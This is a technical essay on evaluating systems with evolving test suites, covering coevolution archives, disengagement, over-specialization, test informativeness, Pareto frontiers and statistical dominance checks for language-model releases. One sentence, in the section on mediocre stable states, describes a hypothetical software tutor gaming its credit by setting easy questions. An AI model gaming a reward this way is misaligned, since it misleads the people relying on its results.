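De Jong (2005) introduced MaxSolve with a guarantee of monotonic progress for the highest average score, yet Ficici's ideal algorithm can get worse under that same solution concept. Both results can be right if they measure progress on different tests. In the example of X and Y, the best system passes one of the known tests at first, then two, and then three once the algorithm has discovered all five. That number never falls, although the true average of the reported system falls and recovers. A guarantee about the tests found so far therefore doesn't carry over to all possible tests. De Jong found MaxSolve more efficient than IPCA on a test problem, for a range of settings, but the two algorithms have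 different goals. MaxSolve may select a system that has lost an ability if it has gained enough others.

Storage is a problem these archives share. Manning (2010), in *Using Resource-Limited Nash Memory to Improve an Othello Evaluation Function*, notes that having no limit on the archive's size might make Nash memory hard to use in a game as complex as Othello, and works with a limited version. Size limits cause trouble even in ordinary multi-objective optimization, where the objectives don't change. *An Empirical Investigation*, which compares archiving methods for such problems, reports that several popular ones sometimes return a set in which most solutions are not optimal. In coevolution, limiting the archive also means choosing which tests to discard, in addition to which solutions.

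## When the tests themselves stop being informative

An archive with limited space needs a rule for choosing which tests to keep. The hardest tests are not always the best ones to keep, because a test that every system fails shows no more about how the systems differ than a test that every system passes. Even tests that separate the systems well can be a poor guide to progress if they cover too few abilities or if the systems and the tests have both stopped improving.

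### Scoring a test by its distinctions

Recall that a pass/fail test makes p(n − p) distinctions if p of the n systems pass it. For ten systems:

| Systems that pass | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinctions | 0 | 9 | 21 | 25 | 21 | 9 | 0 |

By this count, a test that nine systems pass is worth as much as a test that only one passes, although the first may look nearly obsolete.

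Counting the distinctions each test makes doesn't account for duplication. In the matrix for releases M1, M2 and M3, t2 makes no distinctions and every other test makes two. Yet t1 is more valuable than t5, because t4 makes the same distinctions as t5, while t1 is the only test on which M3 does worse than another release.

Ting-Shuo Yo and Edwin de Jong correct for this in *A comparison of evaluation methods in coevolution* with weighted informativeness, which divides the credit for each distinction equally among the tests that make it.

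| Does better | Does worse | Tests that make the distinction | Credit for each test |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | M3 | t1 | 1 |
| M2 | M3 | t1 | 1 |
| M2 | M1 | t3, t6 | 0.5 |
| M3 | M1 | t3, t4, t5, t6 | 0.25 |
| M3 | M2 | t4, t5 | 0.5 |

Here t1 scores 2, t2 scores 0, and the other four tests score 0.75 each, so the test that the maintainers retired in version 2 was their most informative.

### Disengagement

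Disengagement happens when one side gets so far ahead that every contest has the same outcome. If every test defeats every system, all the systems have the same score, and so do all the tests. Selection then has no differences to act on, so systems and tests reproduce at random. Mutations tend to damage well-adapted systems, so both sides usually get worse until their contests happen to have varied outcomes again.

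Cartlidge and Bullock, in *Caring versus Sharing* (2003), demonstrated this with a game called Counting Ones. They coevolved 25 systems and 25 tests, each a string of 100 bits that started as all zeros. Each string met five random opponents, and the string with more ones won the contest. The algorithm used only the contest results, but the experimenters could count the ones to see how good each string was. To give the tests an advantage, they set mutation to write a one 75% of the time in the tests, compared with 50% in the systems.

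In a typical run, the tests and systems disengaged between generations 150 and 175 and again between generations 250 and 500. Each time, they drifted toward the mix that mutation alone produces, about 75 ones in a test and 50 in a system, which left a gap that only a very unlikely mutation could close. Disengagement was less likely with larger populations or more opponents per string, because each string then met a wider variety of opponents.

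When no test distinguishes between the systems, every column of the outcome matrix is constant and all the rows are identical. Pareto dominance can't rank the systems, because they tie on every test as well as on average. Their shared score need not be 0% or 100%. For example, if ten systems all pass the same six tests and fail the same four, each scores 60%.

### Over-specialization

Tests can make many distinctions and still cover too few abilities. This happened in de Jong and Pollack's compare-on-one experiments, where systems got worse in dimensions that the surviving tests no longer measured.

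Pagie and Mitchell, in *A comparison of evolutionary and coevolutionary search*, found that specialized tests can help a search while making its results less general. They used cellular automata, which start with a row of cells, each 0 or 1, and repeatedly update every cell by a fixed rule that depends on the cell and its neighbours. Each test was a starting row of 149 cells, which the automaton had to turn entirely to 1s if most of them started as 1s, and entirely to 0s otherwise.

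The simplest systems always give the same answer and are right about half the time. Block-expanding systems give one answer by default but switch if the row contains a long enough block of the other digit, which then spreads across the row. Their accuracy is usually between 0.55 and 0.72. The best systems, called particle strategies, combine information from larger patterns that move and interact, and typically reach 0.72 or more.

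Pagie and Mitchell compared three sources of tests, with 100 runs for each source. Each run lasted 5,000 generations and had 900 systems and 900 tests on a grid. Each system faced only the nine nearest tests.

| Source of tests | Runs that found a particle strategy | Average accuracy of the best particle systems |
|---|---|---|
| Coevolved rows | 86 | 0.76 |
| Coevolved proportions of 1s, in random order | 23 | 0.80 |
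| Random rows, all proportions equally likely | 2 | – |

The coevolved rows were so effective because they developed deceptive blocks, such as a long run of 1s in a row of mostly 0s. These blocks defeated the block-expanding systems and so favoured more sophisticated ones. But the rows then evolved to exploit the weaknesses of particle strategies too, and the systems adapted to rows quite unlike typical ones. Pagie and Mitchell think this may explain the lower accuracy. The two averages cover only runs that found a particle strategy, though, so part of the difference could come from which runs succeeded.

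They also tested five particle systems from the end of one run on the tests of every period and, for comparison, on random rows with the same proportions of 1s. The systems did better on tests from the block-expanding period than on the random rows, but much worse on tests from the particle period. The same systems could thus look better or worse than they were, depending on which generation the tests came from.

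In the matrix, over-specialization tends to produce many columns that repeat the same few patterns. Each of these tests may make many distinctions, but its weighted informativeness is low because the credit for each distinction is split among many tests. Version 2 of the example suite, with its two pairs of duplicate tests, has this problem. Finding which ability is missing requires stored or randomly drawn tests, because the current columns cannot show it. Newer systems do worse on those tests even as they improve on the current ones.

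### Mediocre stable states

In a mediocre stable state, neither side has a reason to change, although much better play is possible. Sklar, Blair and Pollack, who studied software tutors that learn from their students, warn that learning can fail in this way if teacher and student collude. For example, a tutor that earns credit for correct answers could keep setting easy questions, which its students would answer correctly without learning anything. Avoiding both the collapse of one side and an equilibrium in which neither side innovates is still a key difficulty, according to *Adversarial Coevolutionary Illumination* (2025).

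Cartlidge and Bullock produced such a state in a second experiment, the Matching Game. It had 50 systems and 50 tests, again strings of 100 bits. A contest covers either the positions where the test has a one or those where it has a zero, and the system wins if it matches at least 30 of them. The probability that the contest is about ones depends on x, the number of ones in the test:

½ [1 + tanh((x − 50) / 7)]

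This is 50% for a test with 50 ones and 88% for a test with 57. Tests with about 50 ones are the hardest because nobody can predict which contest they will lead to. A system made entirely of ones matches every position in a contest about ones and none in a contest about zeros. A generalist can do well in both but is difficult to evolve.

Cartlidge and Bullock added resource sharing, a common way to maintain variety. Strings that beat the same opponent split one point between them, so beating an opponent that few others can beat is worth more. The systems immediately divided into specialists in ones and specialists in zeros. The tests settled at about 50 ones, since a test with more or fewer would have been easy for one group. The systems won about half their contests and never found the generalist strategy.

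A simplified matrix treats the two kinds of contest as separate tests:

| System | Contest about ones | Contest about zeros | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist in ones | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| Specialist in zeros | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| Ideal generalist (missing) | 1 | 1 | 100% |

With 25 specialists of each type, each contest makes 25 × 25 = 625 distinctions, the most any test can make between 50 systems. Judged by this count, the tests would look excellent. The warning sign appears only over time, when each new generation produces the same two incomparable rows and does no better than earlier ones against stored opponents. Even then, researchers need a generalist from another source to show that better play is possible.

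### Informativeness on the Majority Function

In *A comparison of evaluation methods in coevolution* (2007), Yo and de Jong asked whether rewarding distinctions leads to better systems. They used the Majority Function problem, the cellular automaton task above, but with rows of only nine cells. This gives 2⁹ = 512 possible tests, few enough to run them all.

They compared four ways of scoring systems and tests:

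| Method | Score of a system |
|---|---|
| Average score | Share of current tests that it passes |
| Weighted score | The same, but tests that few systems pass count for more |
| Average informativeness | 0.7 × average score + 0.3 × distinctions |
| Weighted informativeness | The same, but with the credit for each distinction divided as described above |

They scored tests in the same four ways, except that a test's average score is the share of systems that fail it. A system makes a distinction between two tests when it passes one and fails the other. They rescaled the distinctions to run from 0 to 1 and chose the weights of 0.7 and 0.3 partly based on pilot experiments.

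Each method ran for 200 generations with 100 systems and 64 tests, and the results are averages of ten runs. As a baseline, an ordinary genetic algorithm ran every system on all 512 tests. This took 51,200 matches per generation, eight times the 6,400 in coevolution.

Yo and de Jong judged the methods by how many of the 512 tests the best system passed, and by objective fitness correlation. This is the correlation between the scores systems receive during coevolution and their average scores on all possible tests. A value of 1 means the current evaluation tracks the complete one perfectly. In earlier work, de Jong had found that the correlation varies greatly during a run and is high in periods when the systems really improve.

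For the same number of matches, all four coevolutionary methods found better systems than the baseline, and weighted informativeness did best. It improved about as fast per generation as the baseline with an eighth of the tests, while the other three methods were slower. With every method, the correlation started high, because a random initial set of tests is fairly representative, and fell as the tests evolved. In single runs it was sometimes negative, meaning better systems tended to score worse.

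| | Best system on all tests | Objective fitness correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted informativeness | Better than all others | Higher than all others |
| Average informativeness | Better than average score | Higher than both score methods |
| Weighted score | Better than average score | Higher than average score |
| Average score | Worst | Lowest |

When the methods are compared by the quality of their best systems, the p-values for weighted informativeness against each of the others are below 10⁻⁶³. But the t-tests treat each generation as a separate observation, and successive generations of the same ten runs are not independent, so whether the ranking recurs in other experiments is better evidence than the p-values. With rows of seven and eleven cells, the results were similar, although with eleven the other three methods no longer differed significantly in the quality of their best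 systems. On a second problem, computing the parity of six bits, weighted informativeness was again the best of the four, but the baseline beat them all and the correlation showed no clear pattern.

None of the four methods used Pareto dominance, and objective fitness correlation can be higher for a suite that is worse for dominance. If t1 to t6 are all the possible tests, scores on version 1 correlate at 0.94 with scores on all six, and scores on version 2 correlate at 0.98. By this measure version 2 is better, although only version 1 is a complete evaluation set. Scores on t1 alone correlate at −0.76, because t1 is the one test on which the best release does worst.

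### What rewarding distinctions can miss

The combined score still favours difficulty. A test that every system fails doesn't distinguish between systems, but it gets 0.7 for its difficulty. A test that half the systems fail gets at most 0.35 + 0.3 = 0.65. In the example matrix, t4 and t5 score 0.58 and t1 only 0.53, even though t1 is the most informative test. The formula can also mislead when applied to systems. A system that passes everything doesn't distinguish between tests and scores 0.7, while a system that passes 60% can reach 0.72.

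Giving distinctions a larger share would reduce these problems, but a test such as t2, which currently makes no distinctions, would then score 0. This may be why shared credit for distinctions failed on de Jong and Pollack's hardest game, although it had been among the most successful methods in earlier work. DELPHI's parent rule and archives that never discard a test both protect such tests, but the archives require more storage and more matches.

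Faulty tests can also score well. The faulty test t7 from an earlier section, which only M1 passes, earns a full point for its false distinction between M1 and M2. It also shares credit with t1 for showing that M1 beats M3. Both tests then have a weighted informativeness of 1.5. Maintainers who rank tests this way should check the answer keys of the highest-scoring ones first.

### Limiting how hard tests may become

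Another remedy is to stop rewarding tests for defeating as many systems as possible. Cartlidge and Bullock borrowed the idea from parasites, which may survive longer if they do not kill their hosts. They divide the number of systems a test defeats by the number that the most successful current test defeats. The result, x, determines the test's fitness:

f(x, λ) = 2x/λ − x²/λ²

The fitness is highest when x = λ, so a lower λ favours gentler tests.

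| Wins relative to the best test (x) | λ = 1 | λ = 0.75 | λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.89 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 0.94 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.89 | 0 |

At λ = 0.5, the formula becomes 4x(1 − x). If the most successful test defeats every system, this equals 4p(n − p)/n², so the rule ranks tests in the same order as the number of distinctions they make. Higher values of λ give a compromise between distinctions and difficulty.

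In Counting Ones, Cartlidge and Bullock repeated the run that had disengaged, with the same random seed, but lowered λ to 0.75 at generation 250. This prevented the second period of disengagement. With λ = 0.75 from the start, the two sides stayed engaged throughout, and both ended up with more ones than mutation alone would have given them. But the formula cannot end a complete disengagement. If every test defeats every system, all the tests have x = 1 and therefore the same fitness, whatever the value of λ.

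Lowering λ to 0.5 also helped in the Matching Game:

| Resource sharing | λ = 1 | λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No | Cycling, with occasional disengagement | Generalist systems |
| Yes | Mediocre stable state | Mediocre stable state at first, then generalist systems |

Tests rewarded most for winning half as often as the best test moved away from the balance of winning 50% of their contests. They became easier to match, which reduced the pressure on systems to specialize. But Cartlidge and Bullock illustrate each outcome with a typical run and do not report how often it occurred, so it is unclear how reliably the remedy works.

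The main drawback of reducing virulence, λ, is that systems face weaker opposition. With a low λ, the two sides can remain engaged but stop improving well short of the best possible play, a kind of mediocre stability. Cartlidge and Bullock think λ would have to change constantly during a run, and in 2003 they had no successful way of adjusting it automatically. *Dynamically adapting parasite virulence* later addressed this problem.

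Other researchers used knowledge of the task to limit how hard the tests were. In Pagie and Mitchell's experiments, a row of 0s and 1s received credit only if the system misclassified it, and it received more credit the further its proportion of 1s was from one half. Rows near one half are the hardest to classify, so this rule favoured easier tests that still exposed a weakness. Such a rule is easy to apply, but it requires knowing in advance what makes a test hard, which nobody knows for most games.

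Limits on difficulty and rewards for distinctions both depend on the current systems and tests, so neither provides a fixed standard. *Governing Strategic Dynamics* (2025) attributes many failures of coevolution, including cycles and Red Queen dynamics, to the lack of a reference for evaluation that is stable but keeps improving.

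## Why many systems end up incomparable

Dominance becomes rarer as a suite grows, and in a large suite almost every system may end up non-dominated. How soon this happens depends mainly on how closely the tests agree.

### What chance alone predicts

Suppose two systems never tie, and each test is equally likely to favour either of them, whatever the other tests show. Each system then has probability (1/2)ᵏ of doing better on all k tests, so the probability that one dominates the other is

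2 × (1/2)ᵏ = 2¹⁻ᵏ.

This is 50% for two tests and 0.2% for ten.

A similar argument gives the size of the non-dominated set. Line up 100 systems from best to worst on the first of two tests. Only a system further ahead in the line can dominate another, so the ith system is non-dominated exactly when it is the best of the first i on the second test. This has probability 1/i, and the expected number of non-dominated systems is

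1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 ≈ 5.2.

With three tests, the system ranked ith on the first test is non-dominated if no system ranked above it beats it on both of the other tests. On average, 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/i of the first i systems are non-dominated on those two tests, so the probability that the ith system is one of them is this sum divided by i. Adding up these probabilities for all the systems gives an average of 14.3 non-dominated systems, and repeating the step gives the figures for more tests.

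| Independent tests | One of two systems dominates, no ties | One of two systems dominates, pass/fail | Non-dominated systems out of 100, no ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 63% | 5.2 |
| 3 | 25% | 59% | 14.3 |
| 5 | 6% | 41% | 43.9 |
| 10 | 0.2% | 11% | 93.8 |
| 20 | 0.0002% | 0.6% | 99.99 |

The pass/fail column assumes that each system passes each test with probability 1/2. On any one test, system a does at least as well as system b in three of the four equally likely combinations. Identical results on all k tests don't count as dominance, so the probability that one system dominates the other is 2[(3/4)ᵏ − (1/2)ᵏ]. Ties make this probability fall more slowly as tests are added, because a tied test can't rule out dominance, but with 20 tests dominance is rare here too.

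### Real tests agree with each other

Real tests are seldom independent. A system that writes better code than another usually does better on most coding tests. Suppose one system is stronger overall and does better on each test with probability q, independently of the other tests. The probability that either system dominates the other on k tests is then qᵏ + (1 − q)ᵏ. For ten tests, this is 35% with q = 0.9, compared with 0.2% with q = 0.5. But for 100 tests it is only 37% even with q = 0.99, so a large suite can leave a clearly stronger system incomparable with a weaker one.

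Votes on language models show that real measurements are far from independent. In an arena, a user sends a prompt to two unnamed models and picks the better response. *Beyond Scalar Leaderboards* (Shan, Ai and Ren, 2026) used votes from three arenas to compare models on several objectives, such as code, mathematics and creative writing.

| Arena | Models | Objectives | Non-dominated models | Expected if objectives were independent |
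|---|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | 35 | 5 | 3 | 21.5 |
| Web search | 8 | 9 | 5 | 7.9 |
| Images | 12 | 8 | 3 | 11.6 |

The last column comes from the calculation above. All three non-dominated sets are smaller than expected under independence, two of them by a wide margin. In the web-search arena, more than half the models are still non-dominated, so dominance does little to narrow the choice there.

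Automatic checks on single responses show a similar pattern. In *Policy Optimization with Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings*, Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) trained language models to write programs and follow instructions. For each coding problem, the model wrote eight programs, and each ran on the same tests. Yamashita and colleagues trained the model to favour a program over those it dominates, whereas the usual reward is either the share of tests passed or a single point for passing them all.

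Suppose three programs have the results (1, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 0). The first dominates the third, and the second is incomparable with both. Three complete rankings are consistent with these results, because the first program must come before the third but the second can go anywhere. Training raises the total probability of these three rankings rather than the probability of one in particular.

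The difference matters most when one rare test checks something that the others don't. In one experiment, programs had to print "Fizz" for multiples of 3, "Buzz" for multiples of 11, "FizzBuzz" for multiples of both, and the number itself for anything else. Of the 60 inputs, only the number 33 is a multiple of both. After 153,600 sampled programs, training on pass rates gave an average pass rate of 98% but only a 0.03% chance of getting 33 right, while training on dominance gave a 99.3% chance. The advantage was smaller on MBPP, a set of short Python problems, where the smaller of two models solved 44.7% of the problems after training on dominance and 42.0% after the same kind of training with programs ranked by pass rate.

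Yamashita and colleagues also counted how often dominance had anything to say. In coding, groups whose programs had different results but included no dominance pair made up at most about 1% of all groups. For instruction following, where the checks cover things like format and content, they give a full breakdown:

| Responses | All results identical | Different, no dominance | Full ranking, with ties | Some dominance, some incomparable |
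|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFM5, before training | 52.1% | 0.2% | 38.8% | 8.9% |
| IFM5, after | 84.7% | 1.3% | 12.6% | 1.4% |
| MulDimIF, before | 25.1% | 0.1% | 43.5% | 31.2% |
| MulDimIF, after | 88.9% | 0.0% | 10.6% | 0.5% |
| MathIF, before | 23.5% | 1.3% | 45.9% | 29.3% |
| MathIF, after | 47.2% | 0.3% | 41.1% | 11.5% |

The low figures in the third column are weaker evidence than they seem, because eight responses form 28 pairs and a single dominance pair keeps a group out of that column. Even ten independent pass/fail tests would give about three such pairs per group. A response that passes every test also dominates every response that doesn't.

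The last column is more informative about incomparability. Before training on MulDimIF, about 42% of the groups with differing results contained incomparable responses. In coding, at most 7% of all groups contained incomparable responses on MBPP, which has three tests per problem, compared with 14% to 23% on two other problem sets. In instruction following, fewer groups contained incomparable responses after training, largely because more groups had identical results.

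### Reducing many tests to a few dimensions

If tests agree because they measure the same ability at different levels of difficulty, a few scales may replace them. Bucci, Pollack and de Jong (2004), in *Automated Extraction of Problem Structure*, worked out how to find such scales from the outcome matrix alone.

Two tests can share a scale, or axis, if every system that fails the easier one also fails the harder one. A system's position on the axis is the point where it starts to fail. A set of axes forms a coordinate system if one system does at least as well as another on every test exactly when its position is at least as high on every axis. The dimension of the problem is the smallest number of axes that can form a coordinate system.

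Take four systems and five invented tests. The mixed test requires both easy arithmetic and easy spelling.

| System | Easy arithmetic | Hard arithmetic | Easy spelling | Hard spelling | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Q | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| R | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| S | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The extraction algorithm has three steps.

1. It sorts the tests by how many systems fail them. One system fails each easy test, and two fail each of the others.
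2. It removes any test whose failing systems are exactly those that fail one or both of two other tests. P and R fail the mixed test, P fails easy arithmetic, and R fails easy spelling, so the mixed test goes.
3. It takes the remaining tests in order and adds each to an existing axis if it fits, or starts a new axis if it doesn't. P fails easy arithmetic, and P and Q fail hard arithmetic, so these two tests share an axis. The spelling tests form another.

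Counting the tests passed on each axis gives these positions:

| System | Arithmetic | Spelling |
|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 2 |
| Q | 1 | 2 |
| R | 2 | 0 |
| S | 2 | 1 |

Q dominates P, S dominates R, and the other pairs are incomparable, as in the full matrix. A system's positions on the two axes also determine all five of its results, since a system passes the mixed test if it has at least 1 on both axes. Without the second step, the mixed test would have needed a third axis, because the pair that fails it, P and R, neither contains nor is contained in the pair that fails either hard test.

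An exact reduction like this doesn't make any more systems comparable, but it shows that incomparability comes from the number of separate abilities, not the number of tests. If a thousand tests all measured the same ability, they would still rank every system. Some pairs can be incomparable with as few as two tests if those tests measure separate abilities.

Bucci and colleagues tried the algorithm on populations from two versions of the numbers game, averaging ten runs of 2,000 steps. In compare-on-one, its estimates closely matched the true dimension, which ranged from 1 to 16. In compare-on-all, which they call the Transitive game, it consistently found too many axes. A likely reason is that most tests in that game check several numbers at once, and the algorithm recognizes such a combination only if two other tests in the population happen to produce it.

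The algorithm is fast but doesn't guarantee the smallest number of axes. The Coordinate System Archive instead divides all the tests into as few chains of increasing difficulty as possible. By Dilworth's theorem, the number of chains equals the size of the largest set of tests in which no two can share a chain. The five tests above need three chains, because hard arithmetic, hard spelling and the mixed test must each go in a different one. Jaśkowski and Krawiec show that the chains give three axes for the small version of Nim with nine distinct tests, although two are enough. The chains must include every test, whereas a minimal coordinate system can leave out tests whose results follow from the rest.

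*Formal Analysis, Hardness, and Algorithms for Extracting Internal Structure of Test-Based Problems* (Jaśkowski and Krawiec, 2011) proves that finding the minimum number of axes is NP-hard, so no known method is both exact and fast for every large matrix. In practice, evaluators may end up with more axes than necessary.

Extra axes don't affect dominance as long as the coordinate system is correct, though they exaggerate the number of separate abilities. Forcing tests onto an axis where they don't quite belong does more damage. Suppose a fifth system, T, passes only hard arithmetic and easy spelling. T passes the hard arithmetic test but fails the easy one, which breaks the arithmetic chain. An evaluator who still uses the two axes and counts passes on each puts T at (1, 1). Q, at (1, 2), then appears to dominate T, even though T passes hard arithmetic and Q fails it.

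A new system can break an axis in this way even if the axis was exact for all the earlier systems. So can a chance result. If S accidentally failed easy arithmetic once, the two arithmetic tests could no longer share an axis. Approximate groupings, like category averages, can let a gain on one test hide a loss on another, and a single overall rating can hide even more losses.

### Showing dominance with noisy results

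A language model may pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, so evaluators usually estimate a pass rate from several runs. The estimates contain errors, and with many tests even small errors can hide true dominance.

Suppose a new release is much better than the old one on ten tests and exactly equal on ten others. If evaluators compare only the estimated pass rates, chance puts the old release ahead on about half of the equal tests, ignoring exact ties. The probability that it is ahead on none of them is 1/1,024, so the evaluators will almost always call the two releases incomparable, even though the new one dominates.

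Counting only statistically significant differences avoids most of these false reversals, but true advantages then go undetected. Suppose the new release is better on all 20 tests, and evaluators run each test often enough to detect its advantage 90% of the time. If errors on different tests are independent, they detect all 20 advantages with probability

0.9²⁰ ≈ 12%.

To detect all 20 with probability 90%, they would need about 99.5% power on each test.

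To dominate, a new release must be better on at least one test and no worse on any. Checking these two conditions requires different statistical methods.

One real advantage is enough to show that a release is better somewhere, but each test can also produce a false advantage. If two releases are equal on 20 independent tests and evaluators check each test at the 5% level, the probability of finding at least one false advantage is 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which gives a level of 0.25% per test here. This keeps the probability of any false advantage to at most 5%, whether or not the tests are independent.

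Showing that a release is no worse on any test is harder. For each test, evaluators have to assume that the release is worse, and drop that assumption only if the results make it unlikely. The absence of significant losses is not enough, because with only a few runs per test, hardly any losses would be significant, however bad the release.

They also need a margin, the largest loss they are willing to ignore. Without one, a release exactly as good as its predecessor would clear a test only 5% of the time, however many runs they made. With a margin of five percentage points, they only have to rule out a loss of five points or more.

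This claim needs no correction for the number of tests, because the release must clear every one. A release that is truly worse by more than the margin on even one test has at most a 5% chance of clearing that test, and so at most a 5% chance of clearing them all. But requiring it to clear every test lowers the chance of approving a good release. Suppose two releases both pass 90% of runs on each of 20 tests. By the usual approximation, showing with 90% power that the new one is no more than five points worse on a single test takes about 620 runs of each release. Reaching 90% power on all 20 tests together takes about 1,270 runs of each release per test, or some 51,000 runs in total.

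If a release passes both checks, evaluators can report dominance up to the margin, with at most a 5% risk that the claim is false. But choosing margins requires some of the judgement that Pareto dominance was supposed to avoid, because someone has to decide how large a loss is acceptable on each test. Evaluators should set the margins before they see the results, since otherwise they can widen a margin until a favoured release passes.

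### Why ties within a tolerance can form cycles

A margin also makes ties non-transitive. With a three-point margin, pass rates of 90% and 88% count as equal, as do 88% and 86%, but 90% and 86% do not. If each release loses two points on the same test, each one ties with its predecessor on that test, yet the pass rate falls by 20 points over ten releases.

Dominance up to a tolerance can form a cycle in which A dominates B, B dominates C, and C dominates A. This can happen, for example, if one system counts as dominating another when it is ahead by more than three points on at least one test and never behind by more than three.

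| System | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 84% | 82% | 80% |
| B | 80% | 84% | 82% |
| C | 82% | 80% | 84% |

A is four points ahead of B on test 1 and two behind on the others, so A dominates B. In the same way, B dominates C because of test 2, and C dominates A because of test 3. Under ordinary Pareto dominance, all three are incomparable. The circle would remain even if these pass rates had no sampling error.

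Fixed bands avoid the problem. If everything from 80% to 84% counts as one level and everything from 85% to 89% as the next, each test again has a single order, and dominance is transitive. But two systems on either side of a boundary count as different, however close their scores are. Alternatively, evaluators can compare every release with a fixed baseline as well as with its predecessor. This limits the total loss on each test, although it doesn't rank the releases among themselves.

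### Finding the frontier in language-model arenas

When each comparison needs a human vote, collecting the same number of votes for every model is wasteful, because some models are clearly dominated after a few votes while others remain in doubt much longer. Shan and colleagues' algorithm, VB-EGE ("Vector-Borda Empirical-Gap Elimination"), stops collecting votes for a model once its status is clear.

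Shan and colleagues use a stricter definition of dominance than usual. A model strictly dominates another only if it is better on every objective, and the strict Pareto frontier consists of all models that no other model strictly dominates. A model that ties for first place on one objective is therefore on the frontier, even if it does poorly on all the others. Shan and colleagues argue that a user who cares only about that objective has no reason to reject it. The definition also avoids the need to establish exact ties, which no number of votes could do. It would be of little use when each objective is a single pass/fail test, because one system would dominate another only if it passed every test and the other failed every one.

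The theory assumes that each model i has an unknown score θᵢᵣ on each objective r. Model i beats model j on that objective with probability

1 / (1 + exp(θⱼᵣ − θᵢᵣ)).

This is the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons. The algorithm estimates each model's Borda score, its probability of beating a randomly chosen opponent, instead of its underlying score. On each objective, both scores put the models in the same order, so the frontier is the same.

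All models start out undecided, and the algorithm proceeds in phases.

1. It collects more votes for every undecided model on every objective. The opponents come from all the models, including those it has already classified, so that the Borda scores keep the same meaning throughout.
2. It computes a gap for each undecided model. If the model looks dominated, the gap is its smallest deficit on any objective against the rival that dominates it most clearly. If it looks non-dominated, the gap is the smallest difference in scores on which its own status, or the classification of another model relative to it, depends.
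3. If the largest gap exceeds a threshold, the algorithm classifies that model as on or off the frontier, and recomputes the gaps for the rest. It repeats this until no gap exceeds the threshold.
4. It then starts a new phase, with half the threshold and about four times as many votes in total for each undecided model and objective.

The method stops when only one undecided model is left, and that model joins the frontier. If the Bradley–Terry model holds and every true gap is above zero, the whole frontier is correct with at least the chosen probability, which was 95% in the experiments. The number of votes needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of models and objectives, and to the inverse square of the gaps, so a gap half as large takes about four times as many votes to resolve. Shan and colleagues prove that no method with the same guarantee can use far fewer votes in the worst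 case.

They tested VB-EGE on votes drawn at random from the logs of the three arenas, and compared it with three methods that keep sampling uniformly. One of these works the same way as VB-EGE but never stops collecting votes for any model, so comparing the two shows what elimination alone saves.

| Arena | Logged results | Draws used by VB-EGE | Saving from elimination | Savings against all three methods |
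|---|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | 73,135 | 86.8 million | 16.5 times | 16.5 to 301 times |
| Web search | 4,305 | 124.3 million | 4.0 times | 1.2 to 15.2 times |
| Images | 23,458 | 8.8 million | 4.6 times | 1.7 to 28.6 times |

All four methods found the correct frontier of the logged data in each of 100 trials. In the general arena, with votes up to July 2025, the frontier consisted of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a version of ChatGPT-4o and a preview of Grok 3. If the only objectives had been general prompts, code and mathematics, Gemini 2.5 Pro would have been the only model on it. Under strict dominance, adding an objective can add models to the frontier but cannot remove any.

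The reduction in draws is real, but the number still needed is far more than an arena could collect. To reach 86.8 million draws, the experiment reused each logged result about 1,200 times on average. In nearly every trial, the last phase used about 55 million draws to settle the final two undecided models. The smallest gap in this arena was 0.44 percentage points, and it takes many draws to be certain about such a small difference.

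Reusing votes also can't remove the sampling error in the logs. Each Borda score in the general arena rests on an average of about 840 logged results, which gives a standard error of roughly 1.7 points, almost four times the smallest gap. Shan and colleagues show that the logged frontier must match the true one if every Borda score is off by less than half the smallest true gap. These logs are too small to establish that the errors are that small, so the three models on the frontier for these votes may not be the frontier for users' preferences in general.

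Which models were on the frontier also depended on how Shan and colleagues scored ties. Their main experiments left out votes where users called the responses equal or both bad, which made up 28% to 38% of the results for the models studied. When they counted these votes as half a win for each side, MiniMax-M1 joined the frontier of the general arena. When they used a statistical model of ties instead, MiniMax-M1 joined and ChatGPT-4o dropped out. The other two frontiers stayed the same, but in the image arena the number of draws rose from 8.8 million to 115 million with half wins and to 472 million with the statistical model.

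## Putting changing tests on one scale

With enough tests, dominance leaves most pairs of systems unranked. A single score ranks every pair, gives the distance between them, and requires far fewer runs. In the previous section's example, showing that the new release was no more than five points worse on any of 20 tests took about 25,000 runs of each release. Showing this only for the average over the 20 tests takes about 620, because errors on different tests partly cancel out.

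A single score is most useful if the tests largely measure one ability, which is partly true for language models. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026), researchers repeatedly hid half of each model's benchmark scores and predicted them from the rest. The median error was below 15% on 35 of 49 benchmarks. *One Capability or Many* (2026) reports that a single statistical factor accounts for 74.5% of the variation in benchmark scores, or 59.6% after removing the variation predicted by another variable.

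Scores on some benchmarks are hard to predict this way. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) used a similar method and found typical errors of 22 percentage points on ResearchCodeBench, 20 on FinanceAgent and 17 on LAB-Bench. A score that summarizes most tests well may therefore give a wrong prediction for the one an evaluator cares about.

Duplicating a test can also change a ranking by average score, though it has no effect on dominance. M2 and M3 tie at 75% on version 1 of the example suite. Adding a second copy of t4 puts M3 ahead by 80% to 60%, while adding a second copy of t1 instead puts M2 ahead by the same margin.

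### Elo and Bradley–Terry ratings

Unlike an average, a rating takes the strength of the opposition into account. In the Elo system, which chess federations use, a player with rating Rᵢ has an expected result against a player with rating Rⱼ of

Eᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rⱼ − Rᵢ)/400)).

In the Elo system, a player's expected score is 50% against an opponent with the same rating, 64% with a lead of 100 points, and 91% with a lead of 400. After each game, the player's rating changes by K(S − E), where S is the actual score, E is the expected score, and K sets the size of the adjustment. The Bradley–Terry model from the previous section uses the same formula for expected scores, in different units, but fits all the results at once instead of updating after every game.

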